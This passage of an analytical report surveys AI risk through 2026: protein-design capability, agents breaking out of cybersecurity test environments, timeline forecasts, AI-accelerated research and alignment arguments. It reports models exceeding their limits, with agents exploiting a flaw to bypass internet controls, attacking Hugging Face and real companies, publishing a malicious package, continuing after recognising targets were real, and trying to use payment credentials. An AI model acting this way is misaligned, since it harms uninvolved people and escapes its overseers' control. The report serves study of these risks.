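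A second experiment tested sequence selection, which specialised models had done in the first. OpenAI redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. In a similar test on fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound. The higher rates are not surprising, since these designs started from proteins already known to bind.

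The specialised networks' lead is shrinking, though neither experiment shows a general model designing a new binder from start to finish. On a computer test of building a protein around a required fragment, 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met the standard, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The general models remained weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and some of their benchmark results may reflect memorised answers, oaoage notes.

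For now, a hybrid gets the best-supported results. The general model turns a request in ordinary language into a plan and a shape, and the specialised models find sequences and discard bad candidates. But a language-model agent may be able to put the hybrid together itself. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an earlier OpenAI model that, when tested with its biological safety filters turned off, was very good at running protein-design software and reproducing published biological AI tools. If the specialised component is already public, needing it delays an attacker only until an agent can install it.

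A binder is also far from being a weapon. Binding is an early step, and researchers still have to test whether the protein attaches only to its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. OpenAI's experiments did not involve pathogens. Making and spreading a pathogen would require laboratory work that no language model can do by itself. People would have to do that work, though a model could advise them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

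The strength of a company's safeguards can change the danger even if the model stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons of known types, though no higher than "low". According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so after disclosing that one of its filters had a gap for 11 months.

### Agents that left their test environments

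Loss of control was mostly theoretical until July 2026. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that several of its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests that month when they used a previously unknown flaw to get round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool OpenAI used to monitor its security.

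Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents found in that search. In each, a Claude model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it available.

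- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and one of them leaked credentials that let the model into a security company's database.
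- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found only one other case as serious. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had already found it. Meta reported similar behaviour by its own models, according to Axios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately left internet access on and saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

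Anthropic at first judged its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a longer assessment, Anthropic describes rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record with edited evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given single pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to judge the system real.

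Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It had predicted the consequence correctly, then persuaded itself that the consequence didn't apply, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. This does not quite fit Yann LeCun's complaint that today's agents cannot predict the results of their actions. A more accurate world model might have made the excuse harder to believe, but it would not have helped if Mythos 5 gave too little weight to its predictions.

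The same run contains a small example of the resource-seeking that Omohundro forecast in 2007. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address. Getting one seemed to require a phone number, which cost money, so Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When these attempts failed, it found a free email service. A temporary goal in a test was enough to produce this behaviour, without any lasting ambition.

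But the incidents lack other features of the classic story. Anthropic found no evidence that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task, cooperated with each other or tried to avoid oversight, and the models did not try to copy themselves out. Each run involved a single copy working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. The agents did not resist being stopped, and the incidents were more a failure to notice them than a loss of control. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, but this was months after the earliest incident. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

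In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that "low" was right for models as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything from it.

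So the reassurance depends on what the models still cannot do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Yet the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

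None of these weaknesses clearly comes from a missing module. Better judgement over several weeks might require continual learning, as some critics expect, or it might come from more training of the present kind. Training does seem able to change how recklessly a model behaves. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

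### Whether harm requires a body

Whether a dangerous AI needs robots matters most when the AI acts on its own. It could try to use networked equipment, or to get people to work for it by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

There is little evidence on this. Mythos 5 opened accounts but failed to pay for a phone number. But agents are getting better at operating equipment. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports two rounds of a company experiment with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks by itself, and people working with Claude took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 worked alone and finished all but one in nine minutes and 35 seconds. It failed to return a ball to its starting position after hitting it, which people had also found difficult. Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics and attributes the progress to general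 scaling. Laboratories may also become easier for agents to operate, since Anthropic has begun testing a shared standard that lets agents control scientific devices. Automated equipment could eventually take over some of the laboratory work that is now a barrier to biological misuse.

It is much easier for an AI to do damage once than to survive afterwards. The worm prototype has no central computer to switch off, but every copy still needs electricity, cooling and working hardware, which depend on people to mine the materials, make the chips and repair the power lines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even that AI would need somebody to replace a burnt-out transformer at a substation.

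An AI that wanted to survive without people would therefore need many capable robots. This is the strongest form of the claim that dangerous AI needs a body, but it covers only one kind of disaster. An AI with long-term goals would have a reason to keep people alive and working until robots could replace them, and it could gain a great deal of power in the meantime. An agent that narrowly pursues a task, as Mythos 5 did, might not consider its own survival, so its dependence on people would not restrain it.

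In the table, "shown" means that a system has done the thing in a laboratory test or in the real world. "Partly shown" means that a system has done it only with substantial help or in a limited setting. "Not shown" means that none of the tests and incidents above demonstrates it.

| Harm | What it requires | Component that supplies it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Turning known flaws into working attacks | Language model with tools | Shown |
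| Cyberattack | Entering real systems | Language-model agent | Shown |
| Cyberattack | Defeating strong, closely watched defences | Language-model agent | Partly shown |
| Biological misuse | Designing proteins that bind to a target | Language model with specialised biology models | Shown |
| Biological misuse | Designing such proteins from start to finish without specialised models | Language model with ordinary code | Partly shown |
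| Biological misuse | Making and spreading a pathogen | People and laboratory equipment, with AI advice | Not shown |
| Loss of control | Leaving a test environment against the operator's wishes | Language-model agent | Shown |
| Loss of control | Spreading beyond any single off switch | Language-model agent with ready-made copying tools | Partly shown |
| Loss of control | Pursuing its own goal beyond the assigned task | Unknown; perhaps training alone | Not shown |
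| Physical power | Operating a robot | Language-model agent with a ready-made robot | Partly shown |
| Physical power | Keeping its computers running without human labour | Capable robots in large numbers | Not shown |

Only the last row clearly requires technology that nobody can yet buy or download. Making a pathogen would require people and a laboratory, both of which already exist. Whether an AI comes to pursue a lasting goal of its own may depend more on how developers train it than on which components they combine.

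## How forecasts of dangerous AI have treated architecture, 2020 to 2026

Language-model agents can already break into computers, but a lasting loss of control would probably take far more capable AI. Since 2020 several groups have tried to estimate when that AI will arrive. They usually forecast a milestone, such as AGI or an AI that could replace a company's researchers, and argue separately that reaching it would be dangerous.

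Architecture can affect such a date in two ways. Language models may be able to reach the milestone with more computing power, better training and better software around them, and then the date depends on how fast they improve. Or they may lack something essential, and then the date depends on how soon somebody invents it and builds it at scale. If p is the probability that language models can get there at all, the chance of reaching the milestone by time t is

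$$P(t)=p\,L(t)+(1-p)\,N(t)$$

Here L(t) is the chance that language models lead to dangerous AI by time t, assuming they can, and N(t) is the chance that a new architecture does so by time t, assuming language models can't.

Suppose p is 0.6, L is 50% and N is 10%. The total is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Now suppose that even if language models can't reach the milestone, they are good enough at AI research to help find what is missing, which raises N to 30%. The total becomes 42%. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured any of them. The table adds a hypothetical sceptic who thinks there is only a 20% chance that language models can reach the milestone.

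| Chance that language models can get there (p) | AI gives little help with research (N = 10%) | AI helps find the new architecture (N = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 34% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 34% |

A sceptic who expects AI to speed up research reaches the same 34% as an optimist who doesn't. Disagreement about language models makes a difference of 16 percentage points in the middle column but only eight in the last, so the more AI helps with research, the less the date depends on who is right about architecture.

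However, Dwarkesh Patel thinks language models would need continual learning in order to discover it. Anyone who holds this kind of view about a missing ability can't simply base N on the current speed of AI research.

Demis Hassabis has given even odds that "one or two big ideas" are missing. This puts p at about 0.5 or higher, since a missing idea might add to language models rather than replace them. His odds don't imply anything about L or N, so they don't give a date, though they are sometimes quoted as a forecast of a long wait.

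### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated the most influential early forecast in 2020 as a draft, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra's method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, using biology as a guide.
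2. Reduce that amount year by year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods.
3. Estimate how fast computing gets cheaper and how much a developer would be willing to spend.
4. Find the year in which a developer could afford the training run.

The biological guides covered an enormous range. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ by the age of 32, while Cotra put the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history at around 10⁴¹. She gave most weight, 65%, to estimates in between, for a neural network that would do roughly as much computation per second as a brain. The cost of training it depended heavily on what she called the horizon, which is how long the network has to act before it gets a useful signal about how well it did:

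$$\text{training computation}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{second}}\times\frac{\text{seconds}}{\text{example}}\times\text{examples}$$

A language model gets a signal after every token, so its horizon is about a second. A network that learned to run a company by trial and error might wait months. With everything else equal, a horizon 1,000 times longer makes training 1,000 times more expensive. (This is a different quantity from METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished system can do.)

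Cotra treated the dispute about language models mainly as a question of how much computation training would take. Someone who thought that predicting text would be enough could put more weight on the short horizon and get an early date, while someone who thought that long-term planning had to be learned by long-term trial and error would get a later one. Her method represented new ideas only as a smooth improvement in efficiency, which seems a poor description of an invention that makes a previously impossible kind of learning possible.

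According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra's median was 2050. Tom Davidson later added the effect of AI on AI research to her estimates and got 2040. With newer data, Davidson's model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. The largest known errors in these forecasts were therefore about the speed of progress, not the choice of architecture.

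### What 76% of researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. One question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. Of those who answered it, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

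The question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, though people often cite this figure as evidence that it is far off. Nor does the figure mean that the chance of failure is 76%, since someone who put the chance of success at 30% and someone who put it at 1% could both tick "unlikely". Under this wording, a respondent might also reasonably have said that scaling alone would not produce AGI while expecting it from a language model with a better memory, or expecting it in 2030 from something entirely different.

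The survey is still evidence that many specialists put p well below one half. They answered around the time the best agents had a time horizon of an hour, and some may have changed their minds since. Answers to such surveys also depend on phrasing. The AI Futures Project mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it.

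### AI 2027 and the models that followed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. Superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) follows by the end of that year.

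The scenario starts with language-model agents and then changes how they learn and reason. In January 2027 the company begins training a model continuously on new experience. In March, thousands of copies of that model help invent a way for their successor to do latent reasoning, which means reasoning through multiple steps by passing large lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing readable text. The scenario is therefore consistent with much of what sceptics say about the parts language models lack. To refute it, a sceptic has to argue that language models can't automate enough programming and research to find those parts, which is harder than arguing that they are not AGI.

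In December 2025 the writers' organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecasting model behind the story with one that has three stages. The first estimates when an AI could take over all of a company's programming (an "automated coder"), mostly by extending METR's time-horizon trend. The second estimates how long AI would then take to match the best human researcher at choosing what to investigate and interpreting the results, which the forecasters call research taste. An AI with both abilities is a "superhuman AI researcher". The third stage covers AI improving itself without human researchers.

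With median inputs, the older model's forecast for superhuman programming was 2027 or 2028, and the new model's was 2032. The date moved mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming.

None of the three stages covers whether language models can reach AGI. The AI Futures Project discusses that question, including whether the current approach lacks originality or continual learning, under the heading of "intuition informed by arguments". Each forecaster considers it privately and adjusts the forecasting model's output accordingly. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "very unimpressed" by most talk of the paradigm's limits, because developers had spent ten years overcoming one supposed limit after another. But he thought continual learning and the amount of data that models need were plausible limits.

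The dates then moved quickly. The first three rows below give median dates for an automated coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026, for the later milestone of a superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) based the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mostly on faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which shows how much the forecasting model depends on judgement.

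By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons, since it is unclear what horizon would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If it is now u, has to reach U, and its excess over one doubles every d months, the wait is

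$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo started from an uplift of 2 and assumed a doubling time of five months, which meant reaching his target uplift of 20 in 21 months, in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, at the upper end of what METR had measured in an experiment, would delay that date by about a year. A doubling time of ten months would delay it by almost two years. The exact size of today's uplift therefore matters less than whether it keeps growing, and a missing component is one thing that could stop that growth.

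The possibility that language models stall may be reflected in the late tail of a forecast. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, and Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. These dates are 40 years apart, while their medians differed by just over two years, so comparing only the medians misses most of the disagreement. Lifland had earlier attributed his long tail to unknown errors in the forecasting model and possible data shortages, not to architecture specifically, but a world in which language models stall would fall in that tail.

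### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The question became less hypothetical in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

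Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR thinks that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. That figure matters more to this dispute than the 1.9, because only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI can lead to further speed-ups.

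METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, though she didn't take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves:

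1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution from methods has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also use computing power. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling it through work alone takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times.
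3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still. Cotra's guess is about ten times.

She points out that Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12, but this is weak support. Their earlier estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was four times, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted it because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 1.6 times for the same period.

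Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI). A bottleneck could still exist, particularly one that would appear only when models have to do something they have never done.

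### The shift to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They called the assessment the biggest single reason. They inferred from it that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, roughly the result of adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the old rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

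They then tried several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations from their existing model that matched the 1.7 gave a median of February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller effect in May.

This last method needs care because the model may be wrong. If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the world may be on one of the model's fastest paths, or the model may be wrong, in which case its fastest paths are not a good guide either. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and said they had published quickly because of the urgency. The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. With METR's all-developer figure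 of 1.4 and the same 80%, the effect of AI falls from about 1.7 to 1.3.

The December 2025 model gave later dates mostly because its makers expected less help from AI in research, and the November 2026 update gave earlier ones because METR measured more such help. Neither change came from an argument about architecture. The forecasters' methods in November all extend a trend in language models or in the people using them. If language models lack something that a superhuman researcher needs, none of these methods would detect it in advance.

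### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, so the figures don't describe all of the staff's work. Better choices could partly explain the rising success rate, but a doubling in seven months is hard to explain by better choices alone.

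Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report adds that some components of the work are being automated but that people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

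These findings can both be true. A company can automate much of its programming without progressing faster if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and Anthropic may use its models more. But if progress had doubled across the industry, the change should have been visible at Google too. By the end of November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that the company attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, and that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models. Either the situation changed within weeks or people at Google use these terms differently. The October finding still has value in either case, because it came from a formal assessment and the later remark did not.

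For the two-route formula, this is much better evidence about L than about N. METR's index measures how well language models do on benchmarks, and OpenAI's agents monitor training runs and write code for existing systems. Improvement in these areas brings dangerous AI sooner by the language-model route, if that route can lead there. A new architecture would also need a lot of programming and many experiments, so faster routine work must help somewhat. But nobody has shown that AI shortens the search for a successor to the language model, and N may have risen much less than L.

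### Does a missing idea mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to estimate N without assuming any help from AI. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in early dates. He lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Yann LeCun's and Gary Marcus's objections mostly concern the transformer, so the field might have to return to deep learning and make a different discovery of about the same importance.

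To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a given time can expect to last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last discovery of that size, a simple version of the rule gives the chance of another within t years as

$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of another discovery as important is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. Deep learning is 16 years old, so the chance of a discovery as important as that is 50% within 16 years and 25% within about five. Alexander remarks that people who think language models will lead to AGI expect it in about the same three to five years.

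The arithmetic is right, but the list is less reliable than the formula. It could just as well date modern deep learning from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its 2022 date for training on human feedback is the date of a product, since researchers published the method in 2017. It also omits backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each weight should change. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and nearly all later networks depend on it. None of these changes would affect the estimates for the transformer, and the 2012 date would shift those for deep learning by only a year or two.

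The choice of which discovery to match matters much more. If the missing idea is only as large as long chains of reasoning, two years have passed since that discovery, and the rule gives a 50% chance within two more. If it is as fundamental as the multi-layer network, 59 years have passed, and the rule gives a 25% chance within about 20 more. The resulting date depends on a belief about the size of the missing idea, which the rule can't estimate.

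Alexander's own list also shows how long the wait for a discovery can be. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, the rule would have given even odds of another landmark by 1985, but by his count the next one took until 2010. The rule put the probability of a wait that long at 21%, so it does predict such waits occasionally, and this case doesn't refute it. A list of the discoveries that led to today's systems also leaves out the promising ideas that led nowhere. The next discovery as important as the transformer might lead nowhere too, or might solve a different problem, so the chance of finding the particular idea that AGI needs should be lower than 25% over the same period.

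Alexander thinks the wait could also be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers is growing and AI may do some of the research. If AI made the search for new paradigms two to three times as fast, a nine-year median would fall to between three and four and a half years. METR's finding would imply a speedup of that size if it applied to this kind of research, but nobody has established that it does.

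He also expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and the data centres now exist. This argument is persuasive for a design that learns from text or in simulation, but less so for LeCun's world models or for robots. RoboJEPA's developers found that varied robot data was the scarce resource.

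Finally, Alexander argues that when language models stop improving, developers will look for a new paradigm and continue making progress with it, and that extending the present trend may therefore give the right date even if language models fail. This assumes that a stall would be obvious. If benchmark scores kept rising while models remained poor at work that no benchmark captures, companies might keep scaling for years before they noticed.

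Alexander shows that even if language models are not enough, it does not follow that there is plenty of time. That conclusion needs a separate reason to think that the missing idea is large or hard to find.

### Slow to arrive, then very fast

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, offers one such reason. He doubts that language models will lead to a different paradigm. On this view, automated researchers built from language models would make better language models, but someone would still have to find the alternative. In the formula, N would stay low even if L rose.

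This is somewhat plausible given how companies use their agents. An agent rewarded for improving the next model has little incentive to spend months on a design that will at first perform much worse, and in Epoch AI's tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas. But a company could fund many unpromising experiments and judge the designs by how fast they improve. Agents could also test the many alternatives that human researchers have already proposed, including LeCun's, which takes less originality than thinking of new ones.

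Steven Byrnes also expects the decisive step to come from outside language models, but his forecast is more alarming. In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, he argues that the human brain runs a fairly compact learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He expects AI that learns as the brain does, which he calls brain-like AGI, to arrive later than enthusiasts for language models think. Once it arrives, he expects it to become superintelligent very quickly, a leap known in slang as "foom", using little computing power by the standards of today's AI companies.

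He expects this speed because he thinks the two kinds of system learn differently. A language model copies people, so even a poor one has some use, and its makers can sell each version while they work on the next. A system that has to learn everything for itself may look useless until its algorithm works properly. By then most of the difficult research is done, and the same algorithm may take the system well past human ability with little further work. AlphaZero is a precedent in a narrow domain. It began with random moves and overtook the best chess programs in hours.

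He expects low computing needs mainly because of the brain. Cotra's figures imply that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32, and Google used more than that to train PaLM in 2022. If the comparison is meaningful, computing power stopped being the main obstacle years ago, and the algorithm is still missing. Cotra had given only a little weight to the possibility of a brain-like training run that needs so little computation.

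AlphaZero is a weaker precedent than it looks, because few problems are as easy to practise as chess and it followed years of visible progress at DeepMind. RoboJEPA, which is not brain-like but also learns without imitating text, improved gradually as the researchers used more computing power. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain), argued that a language model already does something like the job of the cortex but lacks counterparts to the deeper structures, so AGI will probably be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM rather than an entirely new paradigm". Progress would then be less abrupt, with the large companies building on existing products.

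If Byrnes is right, though, the usual forecasting methods fail dangerously. Time horizons, benchmark indexes and programmers' uplift all measure language models. These measures could level off for years while a small group worked on the algorithm, leading forecasters to predict later dates shortly before the group succeeded. A late median forecast would therefore not assure governments and developers of a warning, because the time between the first impressive demonstration and a superintelligent system might be too short to prepare.

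## Whether another architecture would be harder to align

Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be harder to align than a language model, because it would not learn by copying people. He also thinks it would become superintelligent soon after it first worked, which would leave its makers little time to check whether it did what they wanted. On his view, the limits of language models are a reason to worry about whatever comes next, though sceptics usually present them as a reason to worry less.

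### Values picked up from text

Adam Marblestone makes a similar argument in Transformer. A network that learns to predict a huge sample of human writing also learns an approximation of the values in it, which average out to something fairly normal. Developers can then adjust the network to be honest and helpful. A system that learns only from reward doesn't start with these values, so a badly chosen reward can lead to all sorts of behaviour, such as the circling of OpenAI's boat. Marblestone says we may have "dodged a bullet" because companies commercialised language models first.

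An experiment supports the idea that pretraining shapes a model's character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. Text about AI made the models behave worse when a prompt told them they were AI assistants, while extra text that portrayed AI positively made them behave better. The differences persisted after further training on example answers and human preferences. So a language model absorbs values from text, but the text includes decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers. The further training also did not include rewards for completing tasks, which is the part of training that worries Byrnes.

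Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about later ones. He wrote this before the first reports of the 2026 break-ins.

### Competence without human motives

Byrnes sets out his case in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and, more briefly, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He begins by asking how an AI could run a company for years or found a new science. Random actions would never achieve this, so something must explain why the AI's actions work. His argument then goes as follows:

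1. In practice there are only two explanations. The AI may copy what skilled people do, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about.
2. Copying tends to bring human habits and motives with it, because these lie behind the behaviour that the AI copies.
3. Searching brings no such motives. A search favours whatever scores best, including lying and stealing when these work.
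4. A brain-like agent would learn by reward and planning, without copying, so its motives would have to come from its reward.
5. Nobody knows how to write a reward that makes a powerful agent care about people.
6. Without a new technique, such an agent would therefore treat people as objects to use or get round.

Byrnes argues that watching people would not by itself teach an intelligent agent kindness. For example, an agent that sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream and doesn't annoy anybody. It can use this if it already wants ice cream, but the observation doesn't make it want to fit in or to see Ahmed happy. In a language model, however, pretraining turns what the model observes directly into what it does. If people in its training data usually wait their turn, it will write as somebody who waits.

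Byrnes finds it implausible that the friendliness of current language models is merely a front, especially in models from before developers began training heavily on tasks whose results can be checked. He concedes that "Claude seems basically nice" is real evidence about current models.

Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn treacherous given the chance, and incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour. Training on human feedback removes most of the third kind, but raters cannot tell the first two apart, so both grow in proportion. If the three shares start at 60%, 3% and 37%, the first two end at about 95% and 5%. Nice behaviour still outnumbers treacherous behaviour by 20 to one, the ratio the model learned from human writing. Byrnes thinks that training on checkable tasks makes this ratio worse, because it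 rewards success by any means.

He doesn't conclude that companies should stick to language models, because he expects the same danger whether or not these models go on depending on imitation. If they do, he thinks they will never reach superintelligence and somebody will invent a system that does. The alternative is that developers find a way to push them far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require so much learning from reward that the influence of human text would fade.

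The argument's weak point is the claim that the influence of human text would fade, since a model might retain most of that influence even after a lot of reward training. The either-or also has little bearing on an AI that isn't superintelligent but can still do serious harm, such as the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### Kind people learn from reward too

The many people who are kind seem to be a counterexample to Byrnes's argument, since he believes that the human brain learns its behaviour by reinforcement. He replies that evolution built social instincts into the brain's reward system, so most people find it rewarding in itself to follow norms and help others. He guesses that a programmer could write these instincts in dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines would be, and trying to find them is a large part of his research.

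Byrnes also points to psychopaths, who seem to lack these instincts. According to a book he cites, attempts to teach them empathy made them better at faking it. This is some evidence that a good upbringing can't replace the right reward, though therapy for adults is a poor test of what a childhood can do. The human case shows that a reward learner can be kind, as Byrnes accepts, but not that developers would produce a kind one without knowing how.

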